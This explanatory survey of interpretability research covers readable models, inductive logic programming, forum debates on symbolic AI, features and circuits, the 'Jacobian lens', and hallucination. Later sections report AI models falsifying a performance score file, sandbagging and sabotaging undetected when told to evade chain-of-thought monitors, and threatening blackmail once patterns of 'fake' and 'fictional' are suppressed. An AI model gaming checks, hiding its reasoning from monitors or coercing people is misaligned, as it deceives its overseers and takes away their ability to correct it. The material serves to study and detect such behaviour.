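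A leaderboard based on wins does not show how large the differences are. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives average scores over 49 data sets of 0.854 for TabPFN, a well-known tabular foundation model, and 0.828 for XGBoost. TabPFN's lead is small but real, and XGBoost is also opaque. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) says that researchers still understand very little about how models like TabPFN make their predictions.

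Rudin's claim that readable models often match black boxes in accuracy on structured data still looks right, but it may not hold for a particular data set. Her milder proposal, that organisations should try readable models and report the results, therefore seems easier to defend than a ban on black boxes.

A readable model can also mislead its readers about the data. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can have very different curves. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (John, 2025) warns against too readily calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses, because the data may not determine a single set of curves.

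To see why, suppose that m equalled 10d for every past borrower. The formulas 4 − 5d − 0.6m and 4 − 8d − 0.3m would then both equal 4 − 11d and fit the records equally well. But a reader of the second formula would think that debts matter much more and missed payments much less. The formulas also give different predictions for Ana, whose debts take 45 per cent of her income and who has missed one payment. The first gives her a 76 per cent chance of repaying and the second 52 per cent. Rudin sees such a choice as an advantage because an expert can pick the model that makes most sense. But the expert would then be relying on prior beliefs, which the data cannot confirm.

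### Images, speech and language

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and speech than for tables. A table's columns already mean something, whereas a single pixel or sound measurement means almost nothing. The program has to find useful features, such as an edge or a syllable, and networks that learn these features from data have replaced methods that used features researchers designed by hand.

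She still thinks that some readability is possible for images and describes a network that her group helped to develop. It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These comparisons are part of the calculation, not post-hoc explanations. The network was roughly as accurate as the black boxes it was based on. But because it also learns what counts as similar, a reader can see which two patches it matched without knowing why they were scored as similar.

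In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, argued from the history of the field that researchers repeatedly try to build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but that general methods eventually do better because they can use ever more computing power. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat those that relied on human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones such as edge detectors.

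The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still put a great deal of knowledge into learned systems. For example, they designed the standard image network to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, so it does not have to learn to do this. He also objected to the growing amounts of computing power and energy these systems use. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, argued that human knowledge matters less when data are plentiful but has to fill the gaps when they are scarce. A program can generate as many games of Go as it needs, while data on a rare disease are limited by the number of patients who have it.

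Sutton's essay is a stronger argument against hand-written knowledge than against symbolic systems. The two general methods he favors are learning and search, and a SAT solver or a chess program can search through symbols. CORELS also uses search to learn its rules. The essay is mainly about performance, so even if Sutton is right, the winning systems may not be transparent or safe.

### Do people notice a readable model's mistakes?

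Supporters of readable models often assume that people who can see how a model works will notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used two facts for some participants (floor area and number of bathrooms) and eight for others. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

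In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. This task directly tests simulatability, the strictest of Lipton's three kinds of transparency. But these people followed the model's advice no more closely than those who saw the eight-fact black box, even though the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

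The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment with prices closer to the US average had the same result.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that seeing the weights had overwhelmed people and made them overlook the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse than the others, as before, but with it they did about as well.

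The participants were members of the public recruited online, and they used one type of model for one task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that doctors or data scientists might behave differently. The results still undermine the inference that a transparent model is safe, because people can predict a simple model's outputs and still fail to notice when one is absurd. In these experiments, a plain warning helped people more than seeing the model's weights did.

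Yet the researchers themselves benefited from transparency. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. Such an inspection could matter even more in a medical case Lipton describes, where a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients could lose the treatment that had protected them. A specialist who studies a readable model before anyone uses it has a good chance of finding such a fault, but a busy user who sees one prediction at a time may miss it.

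### Inductive logic programming: learning rules from examples

CORELS learns rules about the columns of a table. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns more general rules, with variables that can stand for any person or object. The user supplies background knowledge, examples where the target statement is true and examples where it is false. The program looks for rules that imply all the true examples and none of the false ones.

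Suppose we want it to learn what "grandparent" means. The background knowledge consists of four facts:

- parent(Ada, Ben)
- parent(Ben, Cleo)
- parent(Eve, Flo)
- parent(Flo, Gus)

The true examples are grandparent(Ada, Cleo) and grandparent(Eve, Gus). The false ones are grandparent(Ada, Ben), grandparent(Cleo, Ada) and grandparent(Ada, Gus). One common method starts with the most general rule and adds conditions:

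1. "X is a grandparent of Y", with no conditions. This covers both true examples but also all the false ones.
2. "… if X is a parent of Y." This covers neither true example, so the program rejects it.
3. "… if X is a parent of some Z." This covers both true examples and rules out Cleo, who has no children, but it still makes Ada a grandparent of Ben and Gus.
4. "… if X is a parent of some Z, and Z is a parent of Y." This covers both true examples and none of the false ones.

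The program has learned a correct definition from five examples, and the definition also applies to families outside those examples. Neural networks usually need far more data. ILP needs so few examples partly because the user restricts the search, such as by limiting the length of rules and the relations they can use. If the user restricts it too much, they are practically writing the answer.

Rules like these have several advantages over a neural network's weights. The first is that a user can sometimes guarantee that the rules meet a specification. For example, the user can add to the background knowledge that nobody is their own grandparent, and some ILP systems will then accept only rules consistent with it. Training a neural network usually just penalises violations, which makes them less likely but does not rule them out. The ILP guarantee may fail in systems that tolerate errors in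 the examples or work with probabilities, and many requirements, above all human values, are hard to write in logic.

Learned logic programs are often simple to verify because they are often short, although in the worst case verification is just as hard for logic programs as for neural networks. For example, if Ada were her own grandparent, then by the grandparent rule she would be a parent of some Z, and Z would be a parent of Ada. If the background knowledge includes the fact that two people cannot be each other's parents, this is a contradiction, so the rule cannot make anyone their own grandparent.

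The results for robustness are mixed. Renaming the people or repeating an example doesn't change the learned rule, although in some systems the order of the examples affects which rule the program finds first. A false example can do much more damage. If Ada is Ben's parent but someone lists grandparent(Ada, Ben) as true, the program can cover the error by adding a second rule, "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Y", which makes every parent a grandparent. Neural networks tend to cope better with an occasional wrong label, but tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make them fail.

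Rules are also easier to edit than neural networks. To count the parents of step-parents as grandparents, we would add one rule and leave the old one alone. Changing a neural network usually means more training, with side effects that are hard to predict. In a large program, however, an added rule can interact with others, as DEC's engineers found with XCON.

Readers can follow the learned rule without a separate explanation. In a study with 16 participants, people who saw a learned program could apply a concept they had failed to work out themselves, although this was harder with more complex programs. Some ILP systems invent new relations to shorten their rules, and readers then have to work out what these relations mean.

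These advantages have not made ILP competitive outside a few areas. It needs data in symbolic form, such as family trees or molecular structures, and by 2021 it was far behind neural networks on almost every task. Neural networks had become dominant even in chemistry and in predicting protein structure, where ILP had once done well. ILP had only about 130 known researchers worldwide in 2021, compared with roughly 420 at a single deep-learning laboratory, so these results may understate what it could do.

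The hybrids of the two approaches that existed by 2021 tended to lose the properties that made ILP attractive. If a neural network derives facts about parentage from family photographs, the grandparent rule is still readable and provable. But the conclusions are only as reliable as those facts, and nobody can inspect or verify how the network derived them.

ILP might still be useful for writing specifications. People often find it easier to give examples of safe and unsafe behaviour than to define safety. An ILP system could turn such examples into rules, which people would check and correct before using them to constrain a more capable learned system. This would work only where the examples are already in symbolic form, and the learned system would still have to follow the rules.

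## Would a large symbolic system be readable? The argument and the evidence, 2022 to 2026

The readable models that matched black boxes on tabular data were small, with a few rules or a few dozen curves. A symbolic system that could do a chatbot's work would have to cover most of what people talk about. Cyc's staff spent 2,000 person-years and got only part of the way. A learning program would therefore probably have to produce most of the content, and whether anyone could read the result is unclear.

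Since 2022, people have debated this question mainly on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites where researchers and amateurs discuss AI risk. Much of the argument is informal, and some of the best points come from readers' comments.

### Wentworth's argument from labels

John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) starts with a causal diagram of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. In the diagram, the season affects how often it rains and how often people run their sprinklers. Rain and sprinklers can each make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

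A program can reason with such a diagram once the diagram includes probabilities. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of rain and, independently, a 40 per cent chance that the sprinkler runs. The pavement gets wet if either happens and stays dry otherwise. It stays dry with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so it is wet with probability 0.58. If we see that the pavement is wet, the probability of rain rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.58, or about 0.52. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, it falls back to 0.30, because the sprinkler is enough to explain the water.

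The words "rain" and "sprinkler" play no part in this calculation. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics and code could describe his sleep, with room temperature and exercise in place of the sprinkler and the rain, sleep quality in place of the wet pavement, and the next day's productivity in place of slipperiness. His argument then runs as follows:

1. The program behaves the same whatever the labels are, so we can replace them all with random strings without changing the model.
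2. The diagram with random strings looks much less readable, so the labels were doing most of the work.
3. Interpreting a model means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. For a neural network, a success would be finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees.
4. For a symbolic model, the equivalent task is to remove the label from a variable and work out what the variable represents.
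5. We are no better at this task for symbolic models than for neural networks.

Wentworth even thinks we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their parts have no names that people could mistake for knowledge of what the parts do. His argument extends McDermott's 1976 warning about programmers' labels to systems too large for anyone to check label by label.

### Five numbers or five thousand

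One reader accepted the warning but thought the title was too strong. The reader compared a probabilistic model that needs M unlabelled numbers to do a task with a neural network that needs N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, people can read neither, and calling one more readable is misleading. The reader suggested a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

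Another reader thought that deep learning systems are hard to read because they are learned, rather than because they are deep. A neural network can be readable if a person decides what each neuron will mean and sets the weights to match, but nobody trains networks that way. On this view, rules are readable mainly because people wrote them, and much less because of their if-then form. In a hand-built version of the pavement diagram, the season might come from a calendar and the state of the sprinkler from a sensor on its valve, so the inputs would connect the labels to the things they describe.

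This is a good answer for systems that people build, although a name can gradually stop matching what it stands for, as "significance" did in MYCIN. It helps less with a system that creates its own intermediate concepts, because those concepts have no names. A program could name them automatically, but somebody would then have to check the names.

The form of a model might still matter because it limits what the model can compute. A Bayes net is a diagram like the one above with probabilities attached, and a known procedure calculates its answers. One commenter argued that if researchers discovered that a neural network was running this procedure on a huge Bayes net, they would count it as enormous progress, even if they could not interpret the Bayes net. Anyone who builds a Bayes net directly already has this much understanding. Someone who replied partly accepted the argument but noted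 that a neural network and a Bayes net, taken without the procedure, are both circuits whose parts interact only with their neighbours.

Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "interpretable". A hand-written program that detects trees by looking for green pixels is very easy to understand in one sense, because anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail in autumn. But in Wentworth's sense it is not interpretable as a tree detector, because the part labelled "tree" does not reliably track trees. For safety, we would want to know both how a program calculates and what its symbols stand for, but written rules make the first much easier to learn than the second.

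### Large programs that people can read

A commenter who works on probabilistic programming gave three examples of large symbolic models that are useful and far more interpretable than neural networks: the Unity game engine, which simulates physical objects; Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Perhaps no one person understands all of such a program, but teams can understand and improve its parts.

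But people designed all three. The commenter admitted that program synthesis, in which software writes programs, was only beginning to reproduce this ability. Its readable successes tend to come from areas where researchers have already chosen meaningful building blocks. For example, one well-known system learns a small model of how people write characters by hand.

A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that this would scale to a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. Such a model would have to include the fact that tyres are usually black, etiquette about clothes, and an expert mathematician's hunches about when to try a particular inequality. Those hunches would probably be hard for a program to name in plain language.

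Researchers have also trained decision trees to imitate neural networks. A reader can trace any single output back through the tree's branches. But if the tree imitated a large language model, tracing outputs would help little in predicting what the tree would do in a new situation, particularly when each output became part of the next input.

### Is the difficulty in the matrices or in the world?

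Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and others on LessWrong often describe neural networks as "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a grid of numbers). *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a pseudonymous post (1a3orn, 2023), argues that there is probably no substantially more readable alternative.

1a3orn first argues that general intelligence probably requires a connectionist system, one made of a huge number of simple, similar, connected units. Animals became intelligent by growing more neurons, and neural networks took only a few years to overtake the specialised systems for vision, speech and translation that programmers had spent decades building. Matrices on a digital computer are the easiest to study of the connectionist systems we know to be possible. Living neurons are harder to study because they fire at different times, and even measuring the strength of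 one connection can take a lot of work.

The evidence from evolution is fairly weak. Evolution works by small changes to living tissue, so engineers may be able to build things it never produced. No animal has wheels, for instance. A computer chip is also a mass of simple, similar units, yet the programs that run on it can be readable.

1a3orn's more important claim is that the difficulty comes from what a model learns. Language can describe anything that exists or could exist, so a program that predicts text well must represent a great deal of the world. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any machine learning model that matches the perplexity of transformers will also be very hard to interpret at first.

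Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over n words is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words each time.

Critics replied that the argument undermines itself. Interpreting a network means translating it into a more abstract form that people can follow. If researchers can do this completely, the result is in effect a symbolic program that does the same job. That would mean such programs exist, and it would be reasonable to wish people had looked for them directly.

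A program can exist without anyone being able to find it, though. Anyone can convert a ReLU network into a decision tree with exactly the same outputs, but the tree may be astronomically large, and programs that learn trees from data might never have found it. The critics answered that a good interpretation would be the method the network actually uses, which might be far smaller than such a tree. They also pointed to chess programs, whose hand-written rules for judging positions worked well and were still improving when neural networks replaced them. On this view, designing a system by hand is slower than training one, but not hopeless.

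One reader agreed that nobody would find a powerful model that was readable from the start, but disputed the idea that the structure of neural networks plays no part in making them hard to read. Networks often mix many concepts in the same neurons and contain confused or half-finished mechanisms. Designers can also divide a system into parts with narrow connections between them, such as one part that predicts events and another that evaluates them. Even if 1a3orn is right about how much knowledge a model needs, the way it organises that knowledge could still greatly affect how readable it is.

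### Simple learners that become complicated

Some people hope for a short, elegant program that learns everything else for itself. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, suspects that such a program would soon become as hard to read as a neural network. The procedure for training a transformer is already fairly simple, but it produces a complex language model.

Wyeth supports this with Shane Legg's theorem that a program able to learn sequences up to some level of complexity must be about as complex itself. For any program P that always predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones from the digits so far, a second program can run P and output the opposite digit each time. The second program is longer than P by only a small, fixed number of lines, c, and P wrongly predicts every digit of its output. P therefore cannot learn every sequence that a program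 c lines longer than itself can generate, so a program that learns every sequence from programs of up to n lines must have more than n − c lines.

The theorem is about the worst case, and an AI doesn't have to be designed to predict sequences constructed to defeat it. The theorem also concerns length, which is only part of readability. A telephone directory contains a lot of incompressible information, but anyone can look up a number in it. A model with a billion facts could be readable in the same way if each fact had its own clearly marked place. Wyeth also argues that well-compressed knowledge looks like random noise. This is a better reason to expect a large model to be hard to read, because pressure to be efficient doesn't make a learner keep its facts separate.

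Someone replying to Wyeth asked whether an AI's source code would contain facts such as "tyres are usually black". If so, the code would be unrealistically long and very complicated. If not, the code must describe a procedure for learning such facts. That procedure might be simple and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and what GPT-3 learned is still hard to read.

Participants in a longer forum discussion in August 2025 took up the same dilemma. Some thought the learned facts could be unreadable as long as their format was readable. A learner might store beliefs in a known format, update them by one known method and choose actions by another, and people could prove things about these methods without reading a billion beliefs. Others wanted to separate knowledge from goals. An AI more capable than people will know things they do not understand, but people could insist on being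 able to read its goals.

Participants also compared AI to secure software, which engineers make safe by restricting how they write it. Proving an arbitrary finished program safe is much harder, and even a tiny program can be hard to prove things about. For example, a program can repeatedly halve a positive whole number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, but nobody has proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A program that writes a large symbolic AI would need to follow restrictions as strict as those followed by the people who wrote seL4.

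Wyeth doubts that elegance alone would make an AI safe. A short program can still pursue a harmful aim, and once it has learned a great deal, people may be unable to tell what that aim is, even though the program is simple. But he expects a deeper theory of intelligence to lead to somewhat more elegant and much safer methods, because people could then choose more wisely what a system should optimise.

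### Which premises are empirical

The premise that inference doesn't depend on labels is true by definition. Most of the others are empirical, and nobody has tested them at the scale in dispute. We don't know whether a symbolic model could do a chatbot's work with far fewer parts than a neural network, whether its labels would remain accurate as it grew, or whether anyone could find such a model without training a network first. 1a3orn's prediction is the most precise of these claims, but no symbolic system predicts general text nearly well enough to test it.

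Evidence from smaller systems is suggestive but mixed. DEC's engineers struggled to predict the effects of editing XCON's readable rules, while the seL4 team proved that a program of similar length met its specification. The difference is probably due more to the systems' design than to their size.

The claim that neural networks are black boxes is easier to test, because the networks exist. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, makes a particularly strong version of this claim, arguing that nobody can explain deep learning by interpreting a network's hidden layers. It bases this on a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. It holds that networks have no symbolic structures with a grammar and a matching meaning, so what happens in their layers does not really correspond to anything a person could interpret.

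### Features and circuits

Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) reviews what researchers have found inside neural networks. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude and has a large interpretability team, so he has an interest in the field's success. The early work, from 2014 to 2020, studied networks that classify pictures. It found neurons that responded to cars or wheels and showed how some of them were connected. The car neuron, for example, took input from neurons that detected wheels in the lower part of the object.

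Language models were harder to interpret because only a few neurons had an obvious meaning, and most responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and it lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons. In an invented example, "dog" gives two neurons the values (1, 0), "bridge" gives them (−0.5, 0.87) and "Tuesday" gives them (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts and has no clear meaning by itself, but the two values together identify the concept if only one is present.

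A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller learning program that tries to undo this mixing. It describes the activity x of many neurons as a sum of a few patterns,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each d is a pattern and each f is the strength with which it is present. Training pushes the sum to match x closely while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Researchers call the resulting patterns features. Some are surprisingly subtle, such as one for hedging or hesitating and another for types of music that express discontent. Researchers often use a language model to describe what each feature seems to mean.

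Those descriptions are labels, and they can be wrong in the way Wentworth fears, but experimenters can test them. When Anthropic's researchers greatly strengthened a feature they had labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the label was correct.

A circuit is a group of features that affect each other. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The word "Dallas" activates a feature for Dallas, which activates a feature for Texas through a circuit for location. Together, the features for Texas and "capital" activate "Austin". These steps resemble the short chains of rules that MYCIN printed, except that researchers had to discover the steps in the model.

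Researchers have found only a small part of the features and circuits in these models. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but he thinks even a small model may have a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3 per cent or less. The researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, out of an expected several million. The features found might explain more or less than 3 per cent of what the model does.

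Even partial knowledge can be useful. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic planted a hidden fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei wrote that researchers still could not say precisely why a model chose one word over another, but he hoped that by 2027 such tools would reliably detect most problems in a model.

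### Reading the words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a way to read some of a model's intermediate steps directly as words, which they call the Jacobian lens (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text and updates it in every layer. The final list, h_final, determines how likely each possible next word is. The researchers wanted to know what an earlier list, h, would tend to make the model say.

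They nudged h mathematically and calculated how the final list would change, both at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change. The researchers averaged the tables over a thousand pieces of text,

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

and then applied the model's usual conversion from final lists to words. The result is a ranking of words, and those at the top are the ones that h would typically make the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging matters because a pattern might promote the word "spider" in one odd context for reasons that have nothing to do with spiders.

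Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the method with the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the calculation. To test whether this step affected the answer, the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". If the spider pattern had strength 5 in the list and the ant pattern had strength 1, the swap would make these 1 and 5 and leave everything else unchanged. After the swap, Claude answered 6.

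One edit can also change several answers. The researchers asked Claude about France's capital, language, continent and currency, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" each time. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The four calculations evidently got the country from the same place, much as four rules in a knowledge base might use one stored fact.

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a concept's representation this method captures. They asked Claude to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped in the pattern for another member of the category. When they used patterns from the lens, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

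They then took a different, more complete pattern for each concept, recorded when someone asked Claude to talk about it, and split it into the part the lens could express and the rest. The expressible part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variation, yet swapping it worked in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest at the same strength worked in 5 per cent, and in none when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the expressible part in later layers.

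The part of the activity that the lens can express, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in any layer. When they removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. The lens therefore seems to read a small part of the network that matters a great deal for deliberate reasoning, but it leaves out most of the processing behind fluent speech. In one test, Claude correctly continued a sentence with an adjective, though neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readings.

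These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in a network's layers is interpretable. They also meet part of Wentworth's challenge, because the researchers get a word for each pattern from its effects, without a programmer having to choose one. But the lens gives a ranking of words, which has no grammar, so it reveals much less than a logical statement would. If the ranking contained "dog", "man" and "bites", a reader would not know who bit whom, even if the network itself represents the difference.

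The method is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or fragment in the model's vocabulary), and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Anthropic also studied its own models, though it invited outside commentary, and Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

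### Written reasoning and proof traces

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like one of MYCIN's explanations or a formal proof, but it is more text from the same network. Nothing guarantees that the answer depends on the reasons given or that the text includes every reason that mattered.

The spider experiment shows that a model can use an intermediate step without writing it. Claude can also carry out a separate task silently. The researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. It wrote only the sentence, but meanwhile the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

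Such silent steps are harmless in arithmetic, but they matter when a model does something wrong. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it on a task where it had to improve a system's performance score. Instead of improving the system, the model edited the file of scores. The word "realistic" appeared in the lens as it decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false numbers. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflected an aim of making the numbers look plausible. That is a reasonable guess, but the word could have other explanations.

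In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never blackmailed him, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour had apparently depended partly on treating the situation as a test, and nobody could have learned this from the behaviour alone.

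Companies nevertheless use chains of thought to monitor their models, because a plan that a model writes down is easy to catch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out certain kinds of sabotage undetected.

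The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a stronger description from the company's technical documentation, a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths.

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people instructed Astra to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found no sign that the model concealed messages inside innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggested that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But people most need a monitor when a model tries to hide something, and OpenAI concluded that they need ways to examine models beyond reading their chains of thought.

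Network design could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their data through the same layers more than once. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. Anthropic notes that Claude's silent reasoning on each word is limited to one pass through its layers, and that Claude can make up for this by writing its steps down. A looped model would presumably have less need to write down its steps.

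### Deleting a rule and editing a network

If the bank deletes rule 2, which refuses loans to overextended applicants, we can work out every consequence from the other two rules. Overextended applicants like Ana would get no decision, because rule 3 covers only people who are not overextended. Decisions about everyone else would stay the same. The side effect may be unwelcome, but anyone can foresee it, and a solver could prove there are no others.

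In a larger knowledge base, it is harder to change a fact without leaving contradictions. If someone changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, any rule that derives its country from its city will correctly give Italy. But the knowledge base may also separately state that the tower is the tallest structure in Paris, and somebody has to find and correct that statement. A program can help by searching for contradictions, as Cyc's did when ontologists added an axiom.

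Researchers have made a similar change to a neural network by editing a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. 1a3orn lists this among the field's successes. It is harder to make the model consistent about the consequences without changing its other knowledge. A network has no list of the places where a fact is stored or used, so experimenters have to look for side effects by asking the model a limited number of questions.

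Anthropic's experiments show that an edit can change some of a model's responses but not others. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

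| Edit | What changed | What did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Swap "France" for "China" | Capital, language, continent and currency | None of the four answers stayed the same |
| Swap "Spanish" for "French" | Name of the language, choice of author | Language of the continued passage |
| Remove the contents of the J-space | Multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero; summaries and rhymes got much worse | Fluency, multiple-choice answers and finding facts in a passage, roughly |
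| Suppress "fake", "fictional" and similar patterns | Model sometimes threatened blackmail | Not reported |

In a well-organised knowledge base, every rule that needed the passage's language could look up the same statement, so one edit would change all three Spanish answers. Claude evidently had the information in more than one form, and the swap affected only some of the processes that used it. Someone who tested the edit only by asking for the name of the language would have thought it was complete.

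These swaps also alter the model's activity only while it runs, so they have to be repeated each time, whereas deleting a rule changes a symbolic system permanently. To make a lasting change, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved dishonestly less often, even in tasks that nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens, and removing the activity patterns for those words largely undid the improvement.

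That last check is some evidence that the training worked in the intended way, which is more than developers usually know about a trained change. But it establishes less than the bank can about rule 2, because a lower rate of dishonesty in tests does not show what the model will do in other situations.

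## Hallucination in language models, 2020 to 2026

People can check what a language model writes even if they cannot interpret its weights. Its plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations, have renewed interest in symbolic systems. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

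*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes cases with more serious consequences. ChatGPT listed an American law professor among scholars who had sexually harassed someone, citing a Washington Post report that does not exist. It falsely told a Norwegian user that he had murdered his children. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for reimbursement after flying.

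### False about the world or false to the document

Researchers often distinguish extrinsic hallucinations, which are false claims about the world, such as an invented birthday, from intrinsic ones, which contradict something the user supplied. If a user pastes in a contract with a 30-day notice period and the model's summary gives 60 days, the error is intrinsic. Miscounting the letters in a word the user typed is also intrinsic. In ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3".

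An answer can be faithful to a document and still be wrong. Suppose a bank's leaflet gives the debt limit as 45 per cent of income, but the bank applies 40. A chatbot that repeats the leaflet makes no intrinsic error but still misinforms the customer. A summary can be checked against the document alone, but checking a claim about the world requires a reliable source, which may be hard to find.

Some definitions of hallucination are much wider. Li and colleagues also include flattery, oversimplification and giving a false impression that experts agree. These can mislead people, but they are harder to count, so the measurements below cover wrong answers to factual questions.

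### Recognising a true statement and producing one

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its weights to predict each next token in a huge amount of text. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible text. Developers then turn it into a chatbot with further training, called post-training.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make some errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof relates producing valid statements to classifying statements as valid or invalid.

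Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The training text follows a distribution p, which contains no errors, and the model has learned a distribution q. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that q gives to E. For the sorting task, we draw half the statements from p and half at random from E. We use the model as a classifier by calling a statement valid if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If the classifier gets a share c of the statements wrong, then

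err ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that q and p give to the statements above the threshold.

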